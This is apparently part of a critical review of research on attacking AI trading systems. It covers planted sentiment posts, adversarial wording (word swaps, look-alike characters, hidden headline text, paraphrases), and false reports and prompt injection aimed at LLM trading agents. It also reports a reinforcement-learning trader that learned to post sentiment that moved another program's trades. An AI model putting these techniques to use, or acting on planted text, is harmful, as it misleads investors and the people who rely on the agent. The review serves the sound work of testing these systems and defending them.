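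Zheng's results also suggest that a trader may lose little by ignoring some stock-days. Adding posts from evenings and weekends increased the number of stock-days by 48% without reliably improving volatility forecasts. The test used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, with a check on the older Llama 2. It did not cover forecasts of price direction.

Requiring a minimum number of posts doesn't protect a sentiment score if planted posts count towards the minimum. *Social Media Emotions and Market Behavior* (2024) requires at least ten posts per stock per trading session to limit noise. One genuine post at +0.10 and nine planted ones at -0.90 would meet that requirement and produce an average score of -0.80. Counting distinct accounts instead of posts is better, but the attacker would only need to buy nine accounts.

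Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a rule for items that few people have rated. They prove that neither the mean nor the median can guarantee a small fixed limit on one voter's effect, since a lone dishonest voter sets the result when nobody else votes. Their rule chooses the score z that minimizes z²/(2L) plus the sum of the distances from z to each vote. The first term pulls the score towards 0, and no voter can move the score by more than L.

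With L set to 0.01, one planted vote on a stock that nobody else has discussed moves its score only to -0.01, and pushing the score below -0.30 takes more than 30 such votes. The rule is just as slow to respond to sincere shareholders, so it would miss a warning from two or three of them. It also limits each account's influence, not each person's, so an attacker can still combine many bought accounts.

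### Byrd's simulated market

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a trading program would learn to manipulate a feed without being told to. The program used reinforcement learning. It tried actions and adjusted its behaviour according to a reward, which was the percentage change in its portfolio's value.

The simulated exchange replayed every Nasdaq order for eight large companies' shares and one index fund over five days, a total of 45 stock-days. The programs' own orders joined the replayed ones and could affect prices. Byrd had Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters write the feed's more than 500,000 posts, based on short runs of real orders. Some posts imitated analysts, and others imitated traders whose mood matched the next real order.

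A second program, the sentiment trader, acted about once a minute on a random sample of recent posts. RoBERTa labelled each post positive, neutral or negative and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The program added up the confidences for each label and acted on the label with the highest total. For example, two positive posts with confidences of 0.6 and 0.7 total 1.30, which outweighs one negative post with a confidence of 0.95. The size of the lead made no difference, so one extra post could reverse the result when the totals were close.

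The learning trader acted about every 30 seconds. It saw its own holdings and recent snapshots of the order book, then chose a number of shares to trade and a sentiment score from -1 to +1. In one condition, Llama turned that score into a post for the feed. In the comparison condition, both programs traded but the learning trader could not post. Byrd ran each condition 180 times. The table shows average profit per stock-day for these conditions and for earlier runs in which each program traded without the other.

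| Condition | Learning trader | Sentiment trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trades without the other | $518 | $11 |
| Both trade, no posting | $533 | -$17.30 |
| Both trade, learning trader posts | $803 | -$19.75 |

Posting raised the learning trader's average profit by about $270, or 50%, with gains in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the learning trader learned to choose sentiments that made the sentiment trader buy or sell in its favour. The sentiment trader lost only $2.45 more, so its losses can't explain most of the gain. The rest would have to come from trades against the replayed orders, which cannot react to a manipulated price as real traders would.

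The gain could also be partly due to chance. Byrd reports no significance test, and profits varied widely between runs. If the runs were independent, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of roughly $200 for the $270 difference. Byrd also doesn't report how often the learning trader posted positive messages before selling, which would be more direct evidence of a pump-and-dump than profit.

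Byrd also doesn't report what share of the feed was planted, so we can't tell from the result how many posts a manipulator needs. Byrd sampled orders for the background posts at 100 a minute, while the learning trader posted about twice a minute. If the sentiment trader sampled all posts evenly, about 2% of what it read was planted. That share could shift an average by at most 0.04, though it could still tip a close vote.

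The most serious limit is that Byrd measured these profits on the same hour of data that the learning trader had trained on. When the learning trader traded without the sentiment trader in a later, unseen half-hour, it made an average profit of only $20.29 and lost money on five of the nine securities. Byrd did not test the posting strategy on unseen data, so the 50% gain is weak evidence of what such a program would earn in a live market.

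Byrd returned to the subject in *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025). In *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), Li, Su and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025, to run ten agents in a simulated crypto market. But they instructed some agents to promote a token and others to trust confident posts, so their study doesn't test whether a program discovers the strategy by itself.

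## Testing sentiment and price models against altered wording

The campaigns described so far use posts that people and models read the same way. An altered-wording attack works only if the model reads a post differently from how people do. To measure how easily this happens, a tester takes text that a model handles correctly, makes small changes that shouldn't matter, and counts how often the output changes.

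### How a test works

Suppose people have labelled 500 posts about Halden as positive or negative, and the sentiment model gives the same label for 400 of them. The tester alters only those 400, since a changed output shows little if the original output was wrong. The tester also limits the changes, for example to one word per post, because an unlimited search could turn any post into a different one.

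A program then looks for a change within the budget that flips the model's output. Say it finds one for 80 of the 400 posts, or 20%. People who haven't seen the originals label the 80 changed posts, and 20 of those posts now get the opposite label. The model's new output is correct for those 20, so only 60 of the 400 posts count as successful attacks, and the attack success rate is 15%.

Some models change their output after almost any edit, so the tester also swaps a randomly chosen word in each post. If 24 posts flip and pass the same check by readers, the random rate is 6% and the search has added 9 percentage points. An attacker who knows nothing about the model should expect a rate closer to 6%.

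The last step is to backtest the whole system with and without the changed posts, because a flipped sentiment label may not change any trade.

### One changed word in a tweet

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* as the first study of such attacks on financial text models. Their data covered 88 stocks from January 2014 to January 2016 and contained 57,533 tweets and 10,824 instances. An instance is one stock on one day, with its recent tweets and prices, and the model predicts whether the price will rise or fall the next day. They trained three models on 9,416 instances and kept 1,408 for testing. The models were Stocknet, an academic model from 2018, and FinGRU and FinLSTM, which encode tweets the same way but use simpler networks for prediction.

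Nobody can edit another user's tweet, so Xie and colleagues copied a genuine tweet, changed one word and added the copy to that day's input, as if someone had quote-tweeted it. The search has to choose which tweet to copy (m), which word to change (z) and which replacement to use (u). If c stands for the genuine tweets, p for the prices, f for the model and c′ for the altered copy, the search solves:

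minimize L( f( c ∪ c′(m, z, u), p ) ) over m, z and u

The attack may copy at most one tweet and change at most one word. The attack loss, L, decreases as the model's prediction moves away from the correct one.

Each choice is a yes or a no, which makes the best combination slow to find. Xie and colleagues therefore let the choices take values between 0 and 1 during the search and settled on one tweet and one word at the end. This allowed them to use the model's gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each choice would change the output. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, so the method assumes white-box access. One version of the search adjusts all the choices together, and the other alternates between them.

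| Model | Random change | Joint search | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

On average, searching roughly doubled the success rate, from 7% to between 15% and 17%. FinLSTM was so unstable that random changes accounted for most of the success, and when Xie and colleagues deleted a word instead of replacing it, searching did almost no better than random deletion. Larger budgets barely raised the success rate on Stocknet.

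These rates are low, but small losses in accuracy matter in price prediction because even the best models get the next day's direction right only about 60% of the time, according to Xie and colleagues. If an attacker flipped 16.8% of the correct predictions and none of the wrong ones, accuracy would drop from 60% to about 50%, no better than chance. A real attacker wouldn't know the next day's prices, so they couldn't target only the correct predictions and would also flip some wrong ones to right.

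A single tweet was also a large part of what these models read. The data averages about 1.3 tweets per stock per trading day, so on a quiet day the altered copy could make up half of the new text, although the models also read tweets from earlier days. One altered tweet among 400 would probably have much less effect.

Xie and colleagues don't report having people check the altered tweets, and some of the ten examples they print would fail such a check. A program picked the replacement words from lists of supposed synonyms. One tweet lists top stocks to buy, and changing "Buy" to "unsettled" makes it sound worse to people too. In another, "Mover and Shakers" becomes "Shoulder and Shakers", which most readers would notice.

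The backtest started with $10,000, bought the stocks that Stocknet predicted would rise and sold them a day later. After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without an attack and 43% with one, a difference of $3,200. The strategy lost money even without an attack, so few traders would have kept it running. The attacker could alter one tweet for each prediction, so the additional loss came from many altered tweets rather than the single word that the paper's title might suggest. The data also left out days on which a stock barely moved, which a trader can't identify in advance.

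IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* quotes Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, as saying that a manipulator needs only a few hundred fake accounts and no access to an investor's model. The experiment doesn't support this, because the researchers used the models' gradients to search for wording changes and didn't simulate hundreds of accounts. Wang could still be right if changes that fool one model also fool others, but Xie and colleagues left attacks without model access to future work. The researchers told IBM Research that traders probably did not use these three models directly, though similar ones were in use.

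### Look-alike characters and hidden text in headlines

Rizvani and colleagues tested two changes to headlines that need no gradients, because the attacker makes the same change whatever model reads the headline. The attacker needs control over headlines, which is harder to get than a Twitter account. The test system started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, using headlines from Refinitiv. In each run, the researchers altered every headline about one stock on one day and left all other headlines from the 14 months unchanged. Repeating this for every stock and day took about 8,000 runs.

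With FinBERT, look-alike characters raised the share of headlines not matched to the right stock from about 10% to 99.1%. The sentiment scores barely changed, so the attack caused headlines to be lost rather than misread.

Hidden text reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines, or 67% according to the paper's introduction. The researchers always added the same negative phrase, so a headline that was already negative could only become more negative. On 1 August 2024, the hidden text turned seven of nine Nvidia headlines negative, and the other two were already negative. The day's average sentiment fell from +0.50 to -0.89. The system averages sentiment over seven days, so the smoothed score dropped by only about 0.20, but it stayed that much lower for a week.

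Without an attack, the system gained 19.2% over the 14 months. A day of look-alikes reduced that return by 3.7 percentage points on average, and a day of hidden text reduced it by 3.2. The largest loss was 17.7 points under either attack, for Tesla on 28 February 2024. The abstract describes this loss as a fall in annual returns, but the results give the cumulative return over 14 months. Rizvani and colleagues attacked every day, regardless of which trades would be profitable, so some attacks raised the return, by up to 4.6 points.

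These losses are suspiciously large. A version of the system that ignored news gained 7.9%, so the headlines about all ten stocks added 11.3 points in 14 months. Losing one stock's headlines for a single day reduced the return by a third of that on average, and by more than the full 11.3 points in the worst case. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed trade shifts money between stocks and so affects every later trade. But an accidental gap in the news feed would do the same. Their main results don't include runs with random gaps, which would show how much of the loss is specific to the attack.

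They also repeated the test with nine other models. The table compares five of them with FinBERT:

| Model | Headlines matched, original | Headlines matched, look-alikes | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

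OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was the sturdiest. Its close relative o3 Pro did far worse, so an operator should test the exact version in use. Without an attack, the o3 system earned 16.8%, less than FinBERT's 19.2%. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and there seems to be no published retest on later ones.

Of the 27 practitioners who answered the survey, 24 considered it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. They were judging a hypothetical scenario, and the researchers had chosen the 83 people they invited. Sixteen respondents said that data providers prepare the news their industry uses. Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside a provider unlikely, but an altered headline could still come from the publisher. Systems that do their own web scraping are more exposed. Of four popular scraping libraries, three kept hidden text and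 none converted look-alike characters by default.

Someone who only posts on social media gains much less from either change. Look-alike characters in a company's name would only stop the system from matching the attacker's own posts to the stock, and ordinary users can't control the page formatting that hid the text in this test.

### Paraphrases and reversed meanings

Paraphrases are harder to filter out of a feed than many odd characters because they are ordinary language. Word lists are especially easy to fool this way. In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) used GPT-3 to attack them with reworded sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a standard set of labelled financial news sentences. The attack had a success rate of nearly 99% on the negative sentences.

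Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, tested FinBERT and FinGPT on sentences paraphrased by GPT-4o. In *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, Johnsen reports the figures from the paper's 2026 journal version. On the Financial PhraseBank, the data FinBERT's developers had tuned it on, paraphrasing lowered FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. On two other datasets, it changed about half of FinBERT's predictions and just over 40% of FinGPT's.

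Johnsen calls this a black-box attack, while Leippold and Turetken call it white-box. White-box fits better, because Leippold and Turetken selected paraphrases that were close to the original according to GPT-4o but far from it in the target model's internal representation. GPT-4o also checked that each paraphrase kept the original sentiment, so the result partly depends on how accurate GPT-4o was.

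Many of the failures involve everyday financial phrasing. FinBERT can classify a sentence as positive when it says a company's loss "narrowed" but negative when it says the loss "fell", although both are good news. An honest journalist might choose either word, so an operator has reason to test paraphrases even without expecting an attack.

The direction of the error matters too. According to Johnsen, FinGPT's scores mostly moved from positive to neutral, while FinBERT's more often moved to negative. For a trader, a neutral score removes a reason to buy, but a negative one may trigger a sale. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore lead to very different losses.

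Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested the opposite failure, in which a model's output stays the same after the meaning changes. They selected 317 sentences that named a company or ticker and gave a figure. Gemini 2.5 Flash then replaced the key financial term in each with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", and left the numbers and names unchanged. FinBERT's label stayed the same for 288 sentences, or 90.85%.

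Cioboata and Bildea call this an attack success rate, but they count unchanged outputs, whereas the other studies count changed ones, so the two kinds of figure can't go in the same ranking. Cioboata and Bildea also describe the attack as most effective on positive sentences, although their table shows 89.7% for positive and 94% for negative sentences.

The 90.85% may be too high, because not every swap clearly reverses the sentiment. In one example, a rising operating profit became a rising operating cost, which some readers might call neutral. The researchers report no human labels for the edited sentences. They tested only FinBERT and ran no backtest, so the result doesn't cover newer LLMs or trading losses.

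Still, the main finding is plausible and fits the paraphrase results. FinBERT seems to respond more to verbs such as "rose" and "dropped" than to the nouns they describe. In another example, it labelled a 16% drop in losses as negative. A promoter could exploit this without an optimizer, because even a true sentence about shrinking losses could lower the score.

### What ChameleonAttack's 93.4% measures

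*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate. Its method, ChameleonAttack, first uses gradients to find a string of text that changes the model's output when added to a sentence. The string is often gibberish, and a second language model then rewrites it as fluent English.

The 93.4% success rate is the highest of 32 results and applies to FinBERT on positive tweets. The lowest was 84.5%, for RoBERTa on pessimistic posts about stocks. On the Financial PhraseBank, the method averaged 92.5% against FinBERT, compared with 7.0% for TextFooler, a standard method that swaps words for synonyms. A random search for the added text succeeded 12.3% of the time.

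ChameleonAttack appends new text, so it can alter a message much more than changing one word can. If the added text is negative, the model is right to lower its score. To check whether the meaning survived, Liu and colleagues compared numerical representations of the two versions and found an average similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical. But "profit rose" and "profit fell" can also score high on such a measure. The researchers used an LLM to rate how natural the text sounded, and they report no human labels for the sentiment. The 93.4% may therefore include many sentences that a person would also have rated differently.

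The researchers also attacked three financial agents built on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of them, FinRobot with Qwen3-8B, dropped from 89.4% accuracy to 36.2%. For these agents, they use the drop of 53.2 percentage points as the attack success rate. Dividing it by the original accuracy, as in a test that attacks only examples the agent originally got right, would give about 60%.

The title refers to stock prediction, but all three datasets are text labeled for sentiment or emotion, and there is no backtest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that needing white-box access limits what the method can do against closed models. They tested no large commercial LLMs.

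### From the test to live trading

In live trading, an attacker's access to the model can matter more than the published success rate. Suppose an attacker wants to lower Halden's score with posts that sound cheerful to people, and altered wording turns 15% of them from +0.6 to -0.6. If the attacker publishes 100 posts untested, they average +0.42 and raise the score. With an exact copy of the model, the attacker can test the posts first and publish only those that score -0.6. The attacker can then make up for a low success rate by writing more drafts, so a low rate offers little protection to an operator who uses FinBERT unchanged.

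Even altered posts that fool the model influence an average no more than openly gloomy ones. If 400 genuine posts average +0.10, adding 100 at -0.6 lowers the plain mean to -0.04, however the added posts read to people. The attacker gains concealment, because a person who checks the feed sees only optimism. This method would not suit most of the promoters in the enforcement cases, who wanted their followers to buy, because a post that raises a model's score but sounds gloomy to people would drive those followers away.

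The test data is also a weak guide to current feeds. Xie and colleagues used tweets that are now more than ten years old, and the Financial PhraseBank dates from 2014 and consists of edited news sentences. Rizvani and colleagues used more recent text, but it came from a professional news service. The forum slang, emojis and LLM-written posts in current feeds could make a model easier or harder to fool.

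None of these studies tests a coordinated campaign. Xie and colleagues added one tweet per prediction, Rizvani and colleagues edited existing headlines, and the other researchers scored sentences one at a time. The studies therefore don't show how many altered posts from different accounts would get through an operator's filters. A filter for near-duplicates might remove most posts that copy a genuine tweet and change one word.

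An operator could measure this by replaying recent posts through the whole system twice, each time adding posts from, say, 50 simulated accounts. The added posts would have altered wording in the first run and their original wording in the second. The difference between the two scores would be the effect of the wording, separate from the effect of adding posts.

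## Testing AI trading agents against false reports

If a trading agent sells Halden Robotics shares because of an invented report of an investigation, it may have followed its owner's instructions exactly. Unlike an agent that obeys a prompt injection, it is wrong only about the facts. Selling could be sensible if the report were true, so a tester can't treat the sale itself as a malfunction. A useful test measures how little evidence it takes to change the decision the agent would have made without the report.

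### False reports against prompt injection

For their main test, Wang and Saxena wrote 25 short false items, five for each of five techniques, and 20 prompt injections. They showed each text to their GPT-4o-mini agent ten times for each of 15 US stocks. This produced 6,750 of the study's roughly 10,000 decisions.

| What the attacker adds | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete false event | 79% |
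| Invented readings of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague shift in mood | 51% |
| All false information | 62% |
| All prompt injection | 14% |

In 95% of the changes, the agent switched between buying, selling and holding, and in the rest the order changed by at least 67 shares. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, because the agent never changed its decision in 150 runs on clean text. But Wang and Saxena did not add harmless text as a comparison, and they acknowledge that adding any block of text might have had some effect.

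The gap between 62% for false information and 14% for prompt injection is probably a little too wide. A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse the agent's tools, and this agent had none. Excluding them raises the rate for prompt injection to 16%. The false-information items with one-sided evidence also resembled prompt injections, because they ordered the agent to decide on that evidence alone. Excluding those items raises the rate for false information to 64%, so they don't account for the gap.

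Prompt injection worked much better against a different system. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a team of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) and a smaller version of that model. The agents traded Bitcoin, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple in the first quarter of 2026. When the researchers replaced 10% of the news articles with invented ones, 19% of decisions changed to a purchase in attacks meant to cause buying, and 22% changed to a sale in attacks meant to cause selling. When they instead used prompt injection, attaching instructions to 10% of the social media posts, 24% changed to a purchase and 30% to a sale. The difference between the two attacks is not statistically significant.

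These rates use a stricter definition of success. Na and colleagues counted a change only if the team made the trade the attacker wanted, and they left out days when it would have made that trade anyway. The two studies also differ in the model, the design of the agent and the source of the text, so it isn't clear why prompt injection was so much less effective in one of them. An auditor should test both attacks on the system in use.

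### The trade the agent was planning

The same false item can succeed or fail depending on what the agent already planned to do. Invented indicator readings changed 91% of decisions on the ten stocks that Wang and Saxena's agent planned to leave alone, but only 12% on the five it planned to buy. Apparently, such readings can give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but they rarely outweigh real prices that already favour buying. A false report of a specific event worked on both groups, changing 69% and 100% of decisions respectively.

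The agent had only one planned action for each stock on the test date, so other differences between the companies may partly explain these results. For example, it planned not to buy or sell either Microsoft or Amazon, but false information changed 34% of its decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon.

In a second test, with 22 kinds of invented event, good news changed trading decisions more often than matching bad news. Reports of earnings above expectations changed 71% of decisions, and reports of disappointing earnings changed 22%. A rumour of a friendly takeover changed 78%, compared with 40% for news that the government was blocking a merger. This is probably because an agent can buy on good news but often has no shares to sell on bad news.

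A false report of an SEC investigation, much like the one about Halden, changed only 29% of decisions. In the other 71%, the agent may have believed the report but done nothing because it owned no shares. To find out whether an agent believes false reports, a tester should therefore also try it with shares it would otherwise keep.

Wang and Saxena tested agents that already owned the stock, and none of the attacks changed a decision. But these agents would have sold even on clean text, so the researchers do not count this result as evidence of resistance.

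The agent's vulnerability also depended on the trading style its owner chose. When told to trade aggressively, the agent changed 70% of its decisions under attack, compared with 28% when told to trade conservatively. The conservative instruction stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have left alone, but 70% of attacks still worked on the two it would have bought.

To bet on a changed trade, an attacker needs to know its direction in advance. When an invented event changed a decision, the new decision matched the intended direction 87% of the time. When vague claims about market mood changed a decision, the match rate was 52%, so an attacker could disrupt the agent but would have little idea which way to bet.

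### Signs of credibility

Wang and Saxena's two most effective items were invented reports of a chief executive's arrest and of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue. Each changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. Removing either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest report reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Presenting a claim as unconfirmed reduced success by 60–80%.

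The drop to 0% comes from one item about one stock, with five runs for each version. It shows that an agent can depend heavily on such cues, but the test is too small to show how often agents do.

Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that the publisher's name made no difference to the effect of false articles. They tested programs that search a news archive and estimate the probability of an event. They attributed the same false articles to major news agencies, obscure websites or outlets that appear often in the archive. The articles shifted the estimated probability by 0.21 in all three cases.

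The two results may be compatible. The researchers asked for articles that quoted named officials or analysts, so the text could sound authoritative under any publisher's label. The program also summarized each article before making its estimate, and the summary may have left out the label. Signs of authority in the text could affect a model's output even if the publisher's name does not, though neither study tested this directly.

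Wang and Saxena's agent checked which company a report was about. A false report about a different company changed only 7% of decisions, mainly on Nvidia, where false news about other technology companies sometimes affected the decision. A campaign would therefore usually need a separate false report for each target.

### Labelled items and larger models

In the main test, each false item appeared at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. No real attacker would add such a label, so Wang and Saxena repeated the test on three stocks with 12 of their strongest invented events. They showed each event once with the label and once as an ordinary headline at the start of the news.

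| Model | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A tester who used only labelled items would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. But the item's position changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. The researchers chose the events that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical false report.

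Five strong attacks from the main test changed 44% of decisions by GPT-4o (2024) and 45% by GPT-5 (2025), two larger OpenAI models, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o ignored invented indicator readings and false agreement among sources, both of which conflicted with the real market data it had been given. False reports of events such as an arrest or a resignation, which that data could not disprove, still changed 93% of its decisions.

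GPT-5's results were less consistent. False events changed 43% of its decisions, and invented indicator readings changed 60%. The arrest report didn't change its decision on the two stocks it had planned to leave alone, but for each of the other three, the report changed its decision in between a third and all of the runs.

The 45% for GPT-5 is a rough estimate from 75 runs. It could be too low because the items carried the label, or too high because GPT-5's temperature can't be set to zero and the paper doesn't report how often the model changes its decision on clean text. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are the newest commercial models in the studies described here, and their results may not apply to models released in late 2026. An operator who switches to a newer model should repeat the test with unlabelled items.

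### How much false text it takes

One planted post among 240 barely moves a simple average of sentiment scores, but it can change an agent's decision. In tests on three stocks, Wang and Saxena placed a single false event among 12 to 240 extra headlines, and it changed the decision in all 60 runs. These tests were easy for the attacker, though, because the extra headlines were general market news drawn from a pool of only 12, and none disputed the claim.

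A campaign might instead use many gloomy posts with no dramatic claim. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect grows with the share of planted posts. They used GPT-4o-mini to build a trading team with three analysts, one each for social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator who combined their views. Between 15% and 75% of the posts the social media analyst read were invented and strongly negative.

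The table shows the average change over five runs, compared with runs without planted posts. Forecasts are on the system's own scale, and returns are in percentage points for the month.

| Planted share of posts read | Analyst's forecast | Coordinator's forecast | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | -0.78 | -0.41 | -0.6 | +0.9 |
| 30% | -1.08 | -0.54 | -3.2 | -5.5 |
| 45% | -1.20 | -0.54 | -3.6 | -6.0 |
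| 60% | -1.29 | -0.64 | -4.3 | -6.2 |
| 75% | -1.41 | -0.59 | -4.4 | -6.1 |

The first planted posts had the most effect on the analyst. Raising the planted share from 15% to 75% less than doubled the shift in the analyst's view, whereas it would make the shift in a plain average five times as large. If the analyst read every post in a feed with 400 genuine ones, 15% would be 71 planted posts and 75% would be 1,200. The extra 1,129 posts would therefore shift the analyst's view less than the first 71. Sua and colleagues did not test how many posts an attacker would have to publish to reach these shares, because they assumed that the planted posts had already passed any filter.

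The losses are much weaker evidence than the forecasts, because the experiment covers only Apple shares in November 2021. Gloomy posts cost an agent money if they keep it from buying a rising stock, but they would save it money if the stock were falling. Planted posts that were positive or negative at random also changed the return, raising it by between 0.9 and 2.3 points. A loss of three or four points is therefore not much larger than the changes that posts with no consistent message can produce. A repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, gave similar losses of 1.5 to 6.1 points but used the same stock and month.

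The Sharpe ratios, which divide average return by volatility, are even less informative because they were annualized from only about 21 trading days. Over so short a period, the standard error is around 3.5 even without an attack. The ratio can also rise when an attack lowers the return. When Sua and colleagues attacked TradingAgents, an existing open-source system, with 15% planted posts, its return fell by 2.1 points, but its Sharpe ratio rose by 7.8 because its returns became less volatile. They warn that the ratio is unreliable over short periods, yet their abstract lists sharply lower Sharpe ratios among the main findings.

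Na and colleagues found a similar flattening with false news articles on five assets. When they tried to make the team buy, replacing 10% of the articles changed 19% of the eligible decisions, replacing 40% changed 28%, and replacing 80% changed 31%. These are averages, and results varied widely between assets. On two of the five, the success rate did not rise steadily with the share of false articles.

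Lu and Zhang examined repetition most directly. They took 500 questions from forecasting websites, such as whether the crypto company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, and added as many as ten false articles per question to an archive of 17.4 million. They counted how often an estimate rose from below 50% to above it.

| False articles per question | Estimates that crossed 50% | Average rise in estimated probability |
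|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.27 |

Repeated false news misled the forecaster more, but ten articles had only about twice the effect of one. In the Tether example, five false articles raised the estimated probability of insolvency from 15% to 95%, although the company did not become insolvent.

Part of the effect came from added coverage of the topic, whether true or false. Five balanced articles on the same topic pushed 30% of the estimates above 50%, and rerunning the forecaster on clean text moved 12% across that threshold. The false content of five articles thus accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. Lu and Zhang ran no such comparison for a single article, so the 56% figure probably also overstates the effect of one lie. A test of a trading agent should therefore include balanced articles for comparison.

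These forecasters used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and estimated probabilities without trading. Larger models may be harder to mislead. In Wang and Saxena's trading tests, a text in which several sources seemed to agree changed fewer decisions than a concrete false event did, and it changed none of GPT-4o's. But the two kinds of text made different claims, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if several accounts repeated the same invented arrest.

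### Changed trades and lost money

A changed trade does not necessarily lose the victim money. Wang and Saxena ran their agent through two months of historical prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 borrowed. A single false item left the victim's account an average of $30 better off if it was good news and $125 if it was bad news. These small profits came mostly from ordinary market movements.

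Persistent campaigns had larger effects, though still not always harmful ones. Repeated false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average. Most of that gain came from Micron, a memory-chip maker, and the average gain for the other five stocks was $590. Repeated bad news cost the account $309. The good news also increased the account's risk, making its largest fall from its peak 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. An owner who judged the agent only by its profit could miss that someone else was choosing its trades.

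*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler false reports. Its program made small changes to genuine news, for example to a figure or the stated cause of an event, and learned from the target agent's responses which changes worked. The agent, which traded Bitcoin for 60 days in March and April 2023, changed 16 of its 60 decisions (26.7%).

Ren and colleagues define their other headline figure, 69%, as the share of the items the agent retrieved that were fake. They also describe it as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision, but the figure doesn't show how many of the attacker's items got through. Another method produced a higher share of fake items, 73%, but changed only 9 decisions, so getting false text in front of an agent is not enough to control it.

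The 26.7% also depends on more access than someone posting from a public account would have. Part of the attack altered the agent's prompt to make it, for example, overconfident or afraid of losses. Without that part, 14 of the 60 decisions changed, and without feedback from the victim, 13 did. With only 60 decisions, those differences could be due to chance. The paper's main text does not name the agent's language model or report how many decisions change without an attack.

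The attack reduced the agent's return only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other attack methods also changed its decisions, but under those it earned between 40% and 53%. A high attack success rate can therefore coincide with a higher return for the agent under attack.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss from false reports, in a test with a simulated $5,000 account. The agent chose among about 100 Nasdaq stocks in October 2025. It earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% when the researchers replaced the news and social media posts about selected stocks with invented stories. It made about $317 less with the invented stories than with genuine news.

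That gap may depend on only a few bets. With either kind of news, the agent at some point held more than three quarters of its money in one stock, compared with at most 39% when it read no news. Yan and colleagues report a single result for each condition, so a repeat could look quite different. They do not name the language model. An attacker needs more access to replace the existing coverage than to add posts to it, and most of the paper's other attacks require access to the agent's internal systems.

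They also tested an agent that follows fixed steps, but the results can't show that fixed steps protect an agent, because there is no matching run with genuine news. The agent earned 5.8% with fake news. They call this close to its result without an attack and conclude that fake news barely affected it, but in their other tests this type of agent earned only about 1% when nobody attacked it.

Na and colleagues measured how much changing one decision altered the final value of a $100,000 portfolio. Attacks with false news raised the value by an average of $4 per attempt, and the typical successful attack made no difference. An order to sell, for instance, changes nothing if the portfolio doesn't contain the stock. A campaign that ran for the whole quarter did more damage. When it aimed to make the agents buy, it lowered their return by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on how the team of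 agents reached decisions.

These figures don't measure an attacker's profit, which Wang and Saxena estimate only roughly. They suggest that someone who traded ahead of the deceived agents might make about $10 per agent, or $10,000 from 1,000 agents before costs. The estimate assumes a thinly traded stock and an attacker with capital and fast access to the market.

### Would many agents trade together?

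Wang and Saxena warn that many agents could make the same trade at once, partly because such agents run on a small number of models. If nearly all the agents tried to buy within a few seconds, the firms that normally sell to them might be unable to fill the orders, and the price would jump.

The best evidence that agents would act together is that the same 12 invented events worked on models from three companies, and that invented events usually push decisions in the intended direction. But the published averages don't show whether the same post changed all four models' decisions. If the models reacted independently, a post would change all four about 14% of the time. If every post that worked on the most resistant model also worked on the others, it would be 46%, that model's own rate. Market-wide risk depends heavily on this overlap, which Wang and Saxena could calculate from their records.

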